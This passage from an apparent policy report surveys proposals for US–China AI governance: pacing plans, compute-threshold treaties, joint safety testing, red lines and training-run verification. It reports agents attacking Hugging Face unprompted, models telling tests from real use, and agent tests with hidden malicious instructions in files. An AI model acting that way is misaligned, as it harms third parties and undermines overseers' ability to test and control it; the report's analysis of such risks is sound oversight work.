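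Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither his reply nor Altman's endorses the whole plan.

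Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would reduce misuse by customers but do nothing about recursive self-improvement, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Amodei, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, also wants companies to set standards together while legislators work on laws. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to go public. IFP likewise thinks that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and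 power to coordinate a slowdown.

The outside evaluators partly meet this objection, though much depends on who chooses and pays them. Amodei also asks governments to make other companies admit evaluators. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier development more generally.

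Other critics find the plan too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe good engineering and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of leading the race in order to improve it. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

### What Washington and Beijing said

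President Trump rejected the slowdown within two days of Amodei's September essay. He called such efforts a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). He spoke more calmly to CBS in November but came no closer to agreement.

Trump and Amodei disagree more about how fast to develop AI than about China. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* notes that both want to stop China from catching up. Amodei is stricter on chips. Trump has been open to selling China some powerful ones, such as Nvidia's H200, while Amodei wants the democracies' lead to be as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make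 them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad.

The Chinese government objected to these demands. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. Neither rejected a slower pace in itself or offered to slow down in the remarks that The Korea Times quotes.

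Chinese leaders do treat AI as dangerous. That same week Chen Yixin, a top security official, warned that hostile forces could use AI to threaten China's political security and critical infrastructure. A government that fears its enemies' AI may want better AI of its own at least as much as a general slowdown.

Amodei's terms would make China the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, with more to lose from a pause than the leader. He wants the United States to widen its lead while asking China for restraint. He considers this necessary for safety because he thinks a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Chinese leaders would have to fear AI a great deal to accept a slowdown on those terms.

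### A treaty that takes effect above a compute threshold

Governments cannot enforce a treaty limiting AI progress unless they can measure that progress. Most treaty drafts use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as a rough guide to a model's capability, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge an algorithm or the quality of training data.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed these drafts and used them to design a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. To train a model above the threshold, a developer would have to accept audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Each state would therefore lose the final say over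 its companies' largest projects, but work below the threshold would not be subject to this oversight.

The drafts that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. One H100 running at half its peak speed would reach the lower figure in 23 days. Reaching the higher figure in the same time would take 10,000 H100s. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether a treaty covers small research groups or only a handful of companies.

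Domestic laws have used higher figures. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Some draft treaties add a higher limit, above which they would ban training or allow it only in a joint international laboratory.

Scholefield and colleagues' proposed treaty is appealing because it would stop a project only if auditors found something wrong. A careful developer would lose time and some privacy but could still finish its model. Several governments have already set up safety institutes that the network could build on.

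Auditors may not be able to tell whether a model is safe. Small changes in a test's wording can alter the result considerably, and nobody can think of every way a model might do harm. The UK's AI Security Institute says its own evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Results that look alarming are also hard to interpret. A model that fails a biology test probably cannot help build a biological weapon, but a pass, as with the virology questions, is much weaker evidence that it can.

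Scholefield and colleagues respond by having auditors supplement model tests with checks on whether the weights are secure and whether the company is well run. Those checks would catch a careless company, but they can't reveal an unexpected ability in the model.

In an agreement to limit AI development, it matters a great deal who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues discuss a proposal for tests that would persuade any policymaker that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether amateurs could make a biological weapon with the model's help. Other researchers want developers to show that their models are safe before continuing development. If the evidence is unclear, development continues under the first rule and stops under the second, and two rival states could sign the same treaty with each assuming a different rule.

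### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike an audit treaty, the prohibition would not let developers continue any such project in the meantime. Every country would give up the same thing. Because superintelligence does not exist yet, people could keep the AI they already use, and companies would not have to withdraw any products.

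The statement is incomplete as the basis for an agreement between states. The sentence that Scher and colleagues quote from it does not specify how to decide when scientists have reached a consensus, or how to tell whether a company has begun to build superintelligence rather than a better general-purpose model. The company itself might not know until the model was finished.

Scher and colleagues turned the demand into a draft treaty the following month. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting to see whether a model can do that would be too late, so they set limits far below the level at which they expect danger. States would have to assume that anyone who exceeded those limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence.

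### The limits in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

Under the draft, developers could freely train models using less than 10²² FLOP. They would need permission to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could not exceed 10²⁴ except for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

To get permission, a developer would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing. This would apply in every member country, so a French university that wanted to train a modest model would need the consent of both the United States and China.

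Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. The reason for this number is how long training would take on 16 H100s. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a well-run training job might use half of that, so 16 would manage about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, they would take about 15 days to reach 10²² FLOP and about four years to reach 10²⁴.

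| H100s at 50% of peak speed | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 days | 5 months | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 33 minutes | 6 hours |

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could thus break the rule on permission within weeks but would find the outright ban very hard to break. Scher and colleagues arrive at half these times, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers assumed in the table. Even two years is a long time to wait for one model.

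A cheat with more money could combine small groups of chips. Fifty groups of 16 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month and cost about $25 million at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 a group. The draft covers this case in principle, because it counts chips that work on a job together as one group even if they are in different buildings. But inspectors would have to discover that the buildings were connected.

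The limit of 16 H100s is a compromise. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A lower limit would catch more cheating but be harder to enforce. A higher limit would exempt more small users, though few of them own 16 H100s anyway, and it would let cheaters train larger models.

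States would have 120 days to find all the larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities where necessary, and register them. Companies would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The owner of a smaller group might have to move it into a shared facility and use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

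By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the proposal, people could keep using these models, and governments could hardly stop them where the weights are public. But developers could not use more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further, because they might otherwise reach dangerous capabilities without starting a new model. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting limits below what states already possess, since it obliged its members to scrap dozens of large warships.

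### Who would run it, and for how long

The United States and China could admit other countries to the draft's Executive Council, but all members would have to agree to every new decision. The council would appoint the director-general of the technical body, and either the United States or China could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could immediately change the limits on training, chips or research, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

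This arrangement protects each of the two powers from being outvoted. It also lets either block a change that the other considers urgent, including a relaxation of the rules once researchers think AI has become safe.

States would also have to restrict research into better training methods, because better methods would let developers build more capable models within the same FLOP limit. The ban would also cover research that undermines verification. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting science is normally a bad idea and want to keep the ban narrow. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. But a researcher can think about an algorithm without using a data centre, which makes this part of the treaty much harder to check than a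 limit on chips.

Scher and colleagues want to introduce the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. States could also register chips gradually. In one example, they declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. Starting with the larger sites would let inspectors gain experience on easy cases, but it would also give a dishonest state more time to hide its smaller ones.

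The full restrictions might then last for decades. Amodei hopes that one or two extra years would greatly reduce the risk, because he thinks researchers can learn what they need from current models. Scher and colleagues expect giving AI safe goals to be much harder. They think a five-year pause might help substantially but could also be too short. They also do not want to rely on AI to speed up the safety research, since a system able to solve the problem might already be dangerous.

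### Objections to a long halt

A long halt could lead to deaths by delaying medical advances. Amodei believes that AI could help cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure only a few years later. Scher and colleagues reply that hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models, and that developers could still build specialised medical systems. That would preserve some of the benefit, but if the cures Amodei expects depend on more capable general-purpose models, patients would have to wait for the halt to end. His forecast may be too optimistic, and his company sells AI, but even if medical progress were slower than he expects, decades of delay would do serious harm.

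Amodei also considers a halt infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A halt that bound only democracies would allow this, so Scher and colleagues insist on including China and on stopping other countries that try to build superintelligence. Their proposal depends on enforcement, and they acknowledge that the agreement might fail because of a secret state project or a country that refuses to join.

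The treaty would also give two governments great power over everyone else's research and give every government new reasons to watch its own scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that officials could abuse the system, and they suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers and shared control. They argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the world's most powerful technology.

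That reply is more convincing to people who expect superintelligence within a few years, since they may well consider a council controlled by two rival states safer than a single company. People who don't expect it that soon will compare the council with today's AI industry, in which many companies and universities can train models without asking either government.

The case for the treaty depends heavily on an estimate of danger that experts dispute. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, and that governments would never tolerate such a risk elsewhere. This figure, like the 2023 survey of researchers, is only a summary of opinions.

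Two people can agree on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and still disagree about whether stopping its development would reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, yet he runs a company that builds frontier AI. He thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, while Scher and colleagues think nobody yet knows how.

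The most immediate problem is a lack of political support. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to accept a halt, and the two governments' statements in the autumn of 2026 give little reason to think this has changed. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to support one once they understand the risk, and the staged introduction would let states begin with less demanding measures in the meantime. But they also warn that delay makes the treaty harder to enforce, because more chips spread around the world every year and governments may start to build secret facilities.

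## Shared safety standards, red lines and joint testing

A common safety standard restricts a state less than a limit on training does, so the United States and China can both adopt one without giving up hope of leading in AI. To write such a standard, governments must agree on which risk to address, how to test for it, what result counts as too dangerous, and what a developer must do after getting that result.

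### A worked example: help with biological weapons

If two governments worry that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, they need to define the risk that narrowly, because a model that helps only experts calls for a different test. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from a network of government testing bodies, similarly advises evaluators to settle what they are measuring, and what they are leaving out, before they develop or run a test.

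The most direct test is a human uplift study, which measures how much better people perform with a model than with what they already have, such as internet search. Researchers would randomly assign volunteers without laboratory training to use either a search engine alone or a search engine and the model. Both groups would attempt a harmless procedure that requires skills similar to those needed to make the virus.

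Suppose the governments also agree on a threshold and forbid release if the model raises the success rate by more than 5 percentage points. In a trial with 100 people in each group, 5 succeed without the model and 12 with it. The measured gain is 7 points, but the 95 per cent margin of error is nearly 8 points, so the true gain could be anywhere from zero to almost 15 points. One government could honestly conclude that the model had crossed the threshold, and the other that the result was inconclusive. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take nearly 1,500 people in each group, and the governments would have to repeat the trial for every important new model.

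Written questions are much cheaper because another AI model can grade the answers in minutes, but they do not test laboratory skill. The governments would still have to decide what score corresponds to 5 extra successes in 100.

Finally, the standard has to specify what happens when a model crosses the threshold. The developer might train it to refuse dangerous questions, sell it only to vetted laboratories or keep it unreleased. Timing matters too, because a test just before release comes too late if thieves have already copied the model's weights. Similarly, a filter that runs on the company's own servers gives no protection once the company has published the weights.

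### Agreement on the risks

Governments have made the most progress on the first step. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked on the May 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). The report reviews the scientific evidence and leaves policy to governments.

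The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A treaty would have to choose between requiring safeguards on that basis and requiring them only when there is proof that a model would help, which is a higher bar. The report also found that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that a model is safe.

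*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the report's concerns about biology and cyberattacks in calling for joint US–Chinese discussions of safety testing. The report imposes no duties, so nobody has to verify compliance with it. It may help where each government underestimates how worried the other is. But officials may not believe it, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that national interests could distort such reviews.

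### Joint tests by the safety institutes

Work on common tests happens mainly through a network that ten members set up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

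In a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called a proof of concept, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions. On school mathematics, Singapore first recorded 89.9 per cent, the United Kingdom 94.8 and the United States 96.4. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that their programs extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After these differences were corrected, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

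A reading test produced a wider gap, which came from differences in method rather than a mistake. The model scored 82.7 out of 100 when the American team let it reason step by step and spent extra time on its instructions. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's simpler instructions and 73.3 with the British ones. If a treaty had set its red line at 80, the same model would have crossed it in the American test but not in the other two.

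These teams were allies working on a model that anyone could download. A rival government might have a commercial reason to want a low score on a dangerous ability, and it could get one by asking the questions badly. Without that government's code and transcripts, nobody else could tell whether the low score was deliberate or the result of a bug. NAAIMES recommends scoring every model's answers the same way but adapting the instructions to each model when the aim is to measure its best performance. That is sensible, but the result then depends heavily on the evaluator's skill and honesty.

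Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second exercise, which examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). A model that refuses a request in English may grant it in another language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that the exercise covered nine languages besides English, including Mandarin and Telugu, and that safeguards worked better in some than in others.

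The third exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one part on fraud and leaks of private information, led by Singapore, and another on cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom. The first part used 158 tasks, half on fraud and half on leaks. In some, the user asked the agent directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the job was innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. In a third kind, the user had overlooked a risk, such as a password in posts to be published.

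Two AI models and human reviewers judged what the agents did. An agent failed if it carried out the harm or refused an innocent task, so it could not pass by refusing everything. All the tools were simulated, which prevented real damage but made the test less realistic. Seah and colleagues were more interested in how to test agents than in how these two agents performed, so their results are weak evidence about the safety of frontier AI.

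Neither report lists the United States as a participant. The members that did take part had unequal authority. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that the institutes leading each joint exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling results to writing fraud tasks and tools, but no record shows it running a model. A country that cannot run or repeat a test has to trust the countries that can, which is a poor basis for a standard meant to bind them all.

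In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document. It covers existing automated tests but leaves out human uplift studies, tests of agents and attempts to break a model's safeguards, which are some of the tests a biological-weapons standard would need most.

Secrecy is one obstacle to extending joint testing. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions Canadian advice to publish an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold sensitive test data on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. Attackers could learn from published questions, and developers could train their models on the answers.

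### The Seoul commitments

Companies rather than states took on the last two steps. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable and how it would keep risks below that level. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. Bucknall and colleagues count 13 developers that agreed to publish their first frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

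The companies have been better at publishing safety frameworks than at keeping their promise to stop. Several missed the Paris deadline, and Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft, but 12 companies published or updated frameworks during 2025. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing details of its safety tests. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which is harder to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul.

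Anyone can check whether a company has a framework, but only people inside the company can see whether its staff ran the tests properly and acted on the results. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help with those checks. Each company also chose its own thresholds, so a cautious company could break its own rules by releasing a model that a lax one could release in full compliance.

### Chinese and Western frameworks

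Chinese companies have made similar promises. In the first round, 17 companies signed safety commitments drawn up by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry (Bucknall et al.). In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework much closer to Western ones. It covers biological and cyber misuse, deception and loss of control. For each risk it sets a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" where the risk becomes intolerable. The laboratory reported that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line.

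The larger difference is in what the law requires. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) describes a Chinese system of mandatory registration and testing that began as a way to control information online. Regulators have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots, and are developing safeguards for agents. In the United States, companies wrote their own frameworks, which mainly cover catastrophic misuse and loss of control, and can rewrite them.

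China has stronger mechanisms for making companies test their models, while American companies have more experience testing for extreme dangers. A model could pass a Chinese test for forbidden political content without anyone asking it about viruses. Official Chinese guidance has begun to address this gap. A framework from September 2025 lists loss of control and misuse of nuclear, biological and chemical knowledge among the risks. This guidance does not bind companies until regulators turn it into a required test.

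### Red lines

A red line skips the gradual scale and forbids a capability or use outright. Researchers from China and Western countries agreed on five at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in March 2024, an event that China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) recounts. In their view, no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
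- act to increase its power and influence unduly;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The last one protects the other four, because a model that hides its abilities defeats any test for them.

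In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on red lines with strong enforcement by the end of 2026. The call gave examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left the choice of lines to governments. Nothing the United States and China had announced by November 2026 came close to meeting the request.

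The main objection is that such lines are hard to apply to particular cases. The virus example shows how much the third line depends on the meaning of "substantially". The fourth line raises similar problems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to, but whether they crossed the line depends on how much loss counts as serious. If the line forbids the ability to attack rather than the attack itself, OpenAI may have crossed it weeks earlier, when it finished training the models.

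Two rival states need clearer words than a legislature does because they have no court that both accept. Supporters can reply that law often works with vague words, and that a ban on "reckless driving" still deters people, but drivers answer to a court that both sides accept.

Governments can define forbidden uses of AI more easily than forbidden abilities. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University calls this a clear red line but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. The commitment is clear but very hard to verify, because neither country will show the other how its command system works.

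A red line can have some effect even without inspections. Once a government has publicly called something intolerable, an employee who sees it happen knows to report it, and officials find it harder to excuse. This works better in countries where whistleblowers and journalists can speak freely, so the pressure on rival states would be unequal.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Agreeing on a test usually requires states to work on it together, which can help the other side. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of joint research: it could advance dangerous AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner an opening for sabotage.

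| Area | Could it improve AI? | Could it expose secrets? | Could a partner exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods of verification | Mostly unlikely | Yes, if the work needs details of chips or data centres | Yes, by building in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols, such as common incident reports | Unlikely | Avoidable on less sensitive topics | Not directly, though states can bend standards to suit their own firms |
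| Shared computers and software | Possibly, because they have many uses | Depends on how much national infrastructure it uses | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Tests of AI models | Yes, if partners share ways to bring out a model's best performance | Yes, in fields such as cyberattack | Little with shared questions, more with joint access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be easier areas for rival states to cooperate on. Tests are harder partly because the same technique can serve both safety and capability. Evaluators who told models to "think step by step" got better answers on many tasks, and developers later built that instruction into some products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone trying to create that ability a way to measure progress.

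This limits how rivals could build the biological-weapons standard. They could share the definition of the risk, the design of the trial and the rules for reporting it. Each would probably keep secret its own questions and its best methods of drawing out dangerous answers. The two tests would therefore differ, and the pilot exercise suggests that even small differences could change whether a model crosses the threshold. The partners could first compare their methods on a harmless subject, but that would not prove the secret tests were equally strict.

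Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. A Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, so sharing the designs served both countries, and the United States lost nothing if the Soviet Union ignored them.

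### Safety in parallel

Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, bases a policy proposal on the same reasoning. He doubts that Washington and Beijing can now reach a meaningful binding agreement. He proposes that each make its own AI safer, because doing so protects its own people whatever the other does, while the two exchange warnings and methods. He calls this "AI safety in parallel".

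He would accept some improvement in a rival's capabilities in return for a much larger gain in safety. If a technique makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States should want even its adversaries to use it. Where sharing a specific method is too risky, experts could discuss their general approach to testing, either in the official US–China dialogue or, on less sensitive subjects, in unofficial (Track II) talks.

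Sheehan argues that experts can tell in conversation whether their counterparts have thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. He does not expect either side to trust the other's word. An official can memorise a claim that his country takes viruses very seriously, but he will struggle to discuss the design of a trial that nobody has run. Such conversations are evidence of understanding rather than conduct, since a government that knows how to test a model may still skip the test when a rival is close behind.

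Parallel action covers precautions that each state would take whatever its rival did. It can also help in a stag hunt by showing each state that the other is taking care, but it offers little in a prisoner's dilemma. Sheehan acknowledges that his approach might not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly.

He would refuse if China offered more safety only in exchange for looser controls on chip exports, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not produce good safety work. Refusing keeps the talks focused, but it also gives up a way to compensate the side that is behind, which may be necessary for deeper restraint, according to the models.

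### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify a state if its laws met minimum standards and its regulators could reliably enforce them. To give states a financial reason to avoid weak oversight, members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to that state.

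Aviation, shipping and banking already have comparable systems. For example, the Financial Action Task Force uses 11 intended outcomes to assess how well countries fight money laundering, and it lists countries with weak controls.

Under one version, national regulators would issue three kinds of licence:

- for each model trained with more than, say, 10²⁴ FLOP;
- for companies that train with more than a set amount of compute;
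- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which could not serve unlicensed companies or projects.

Under the example figures, a data centre with 999 H100s would need no licence, yet at half its peak speed it could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks. A developer would still need permission to train the model, but a dishonest one could skip applying and use a data centre that has no duty to report the training run. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to adjust the limits over time.

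For the biological-weapons standard, American regulators would supervise tests at American companies and Chinese regulators at Chinese ones. The international body would assess the regulators, so no inspector from a rival state would need to enter a company's offices. This would make espionage harder, but the body would learn about each company mainly from a government that might want to protect it. Trager and colleagues suggest tracking who owns AI chips and where they are, which would let the body compare a government's account with some physical evidence.

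States often fail to punish rule-breakers because each hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues would therefore make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcement would be the default. However, one large market might leave and prompt others to follow.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think a few major players could start the organisation and draw others in. The threat of exclusion would put far more pressure on a small country that sells software abroad than on the United States or China, whose AI products and home markets other states would be reluctant to lose. Customs officers would also struggle to stop software, especially models whose weights anyone can download.

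The proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its direct authority for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues expect arms control to take longer and hope civilian rules can serve as a testing ground for it. Until then, a fully certified state could still build a military model that its companies would need a licence to train.

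## Checking what known data centres compute without exposing secrets

Nearly every limit or standard proposed so far depends on each state being able to find out what its rival's data centres have computed. Baker and colleagues divide this problem into four tasks. Inspectors have to establish that:

- the rival did the work it declared;
- this work obeyed the rules;
- its known data centres did no other large job;
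- it has no hidden data centres large enough to break the agreement.

Together, these findings would rule out any large violation. A state that wants to cheat will look for the task that inspectors do worst, so excellent power meters achieve little if nobody is searching for hidden sites. The first three tasks concern sites that both sides know about, where the main difficulty is checking what they compute without exposing secrets.

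Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to jobs that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which would leave most businesses and universities alone. The inspectors could work for the rival government or for an international body.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Suppose an American company declares that it trained a model with certain code and data, and Chinese inspectors want to check this without seeing either. They can start by asking for hashes of the files. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from its hash.

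During training, the company regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights at that moment, and gives the inspectors its hash. The inspectors learn nothing about the model, but the company can't swap in a different checkpoint later because the hash would not match.

The inspectors then choose some checkpoints at random. The company loads each one onto a separate set of computers, along with the code and the data used in the next stretch of training. These computers repeat the training up to the following checkpoint and compare their result with the company's. If the company lied about its code or data, the two results should differ.

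Baker and colleagues call this separate set of computers a trusted cluster. The inspectors supply, guard and run the chips so that the company can't fake a match. To prevent the inspectors from taking the model, the company controls everything that leaves the building, including cables, storage devices and radio signals. Only a very short answer comes out, such as "pass" or "fail". The inspectors would still learn roughly how much computing the company did and when, but not how good its model is.

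Verifiers need to repeat only a small part of the work to detect false records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that *k* random checks will find at least one false record as 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the fraction of records that are false. Suppose a training run has 100,000 stretches between checkpoints and the records for 1 per cent of them are false. Re-running 300 random stretches gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record and takes only 0.3 per cent as much computing as the original run. If 0.1 per cent are false, 3,200 checks give a 96 per cent chance.

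Random checks are much worse at finding a lie about a single stretch of training, and 300 of them would catch it only 0.3 per cent of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want inspectors to also run tests that need less computation on every stretch, such as checking whether the weights change abruptly.

A dishonest company might also construct a record that passes when inspectors re-run the computation, even though the company never did the work. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random data order. They can also test whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as a genuine one should. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. A random data order also does not suit reinforcement learning in which the model generates its own training data as it goes. This gap matters because OpenAI uses reinforcement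 learning, and Baker and colleagues think other checks might fill it.

Honest companies could also fail the test. Chips round numbers as they calculate, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two runs of the same program may not match exactly. If inspectors allow for small differences, a cheating company could hide small deviations among them. Baker and colleagues expect companies to be able to remove this randomness from inference with little overhead. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek has since published software that makes a large commercial model give identical results each time, supposedly with little loss of speed.

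Inspectors may not trust the chips they need for an exact comparison. If a Chinese company trained its model on Huawei chips, American inspectors would have to run part of the check on Huawei hardware or ask the company to convert its code for chips they trust. Converting the code would take extra work and bring back the problem of small differences.

### Testing a model without seeing it

Once inspectors have confirmed a declaration, they can check some rules, such as a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, by arithmetic. If a rule concerns dangerous abilities, they have to test the model. They could do this on the trusted cluster or with confidential computing, a security feature of some AI chips that hides data even from the chips' owner and lets only an approved program use it. Both sides read the program beforehand. The chip signs the result with a secret key, which shows that the approved program produced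 it.

Checks that don't expose secrets would remove one obstacle to joint testing. Chinese officials could test an American model with secret questions about viruses. The company would not see the questions, and the officials would see only whether the model passed. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) points out that the questions need as much protection as the model's weights.

Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They inspected the code together, then ran it on data that each kept private. All three wanted the demonstration to succeed, so it was an easier case than one between two hostile governments. Harack considers confidential computing good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not set out to make it withstand attacks by a great power.

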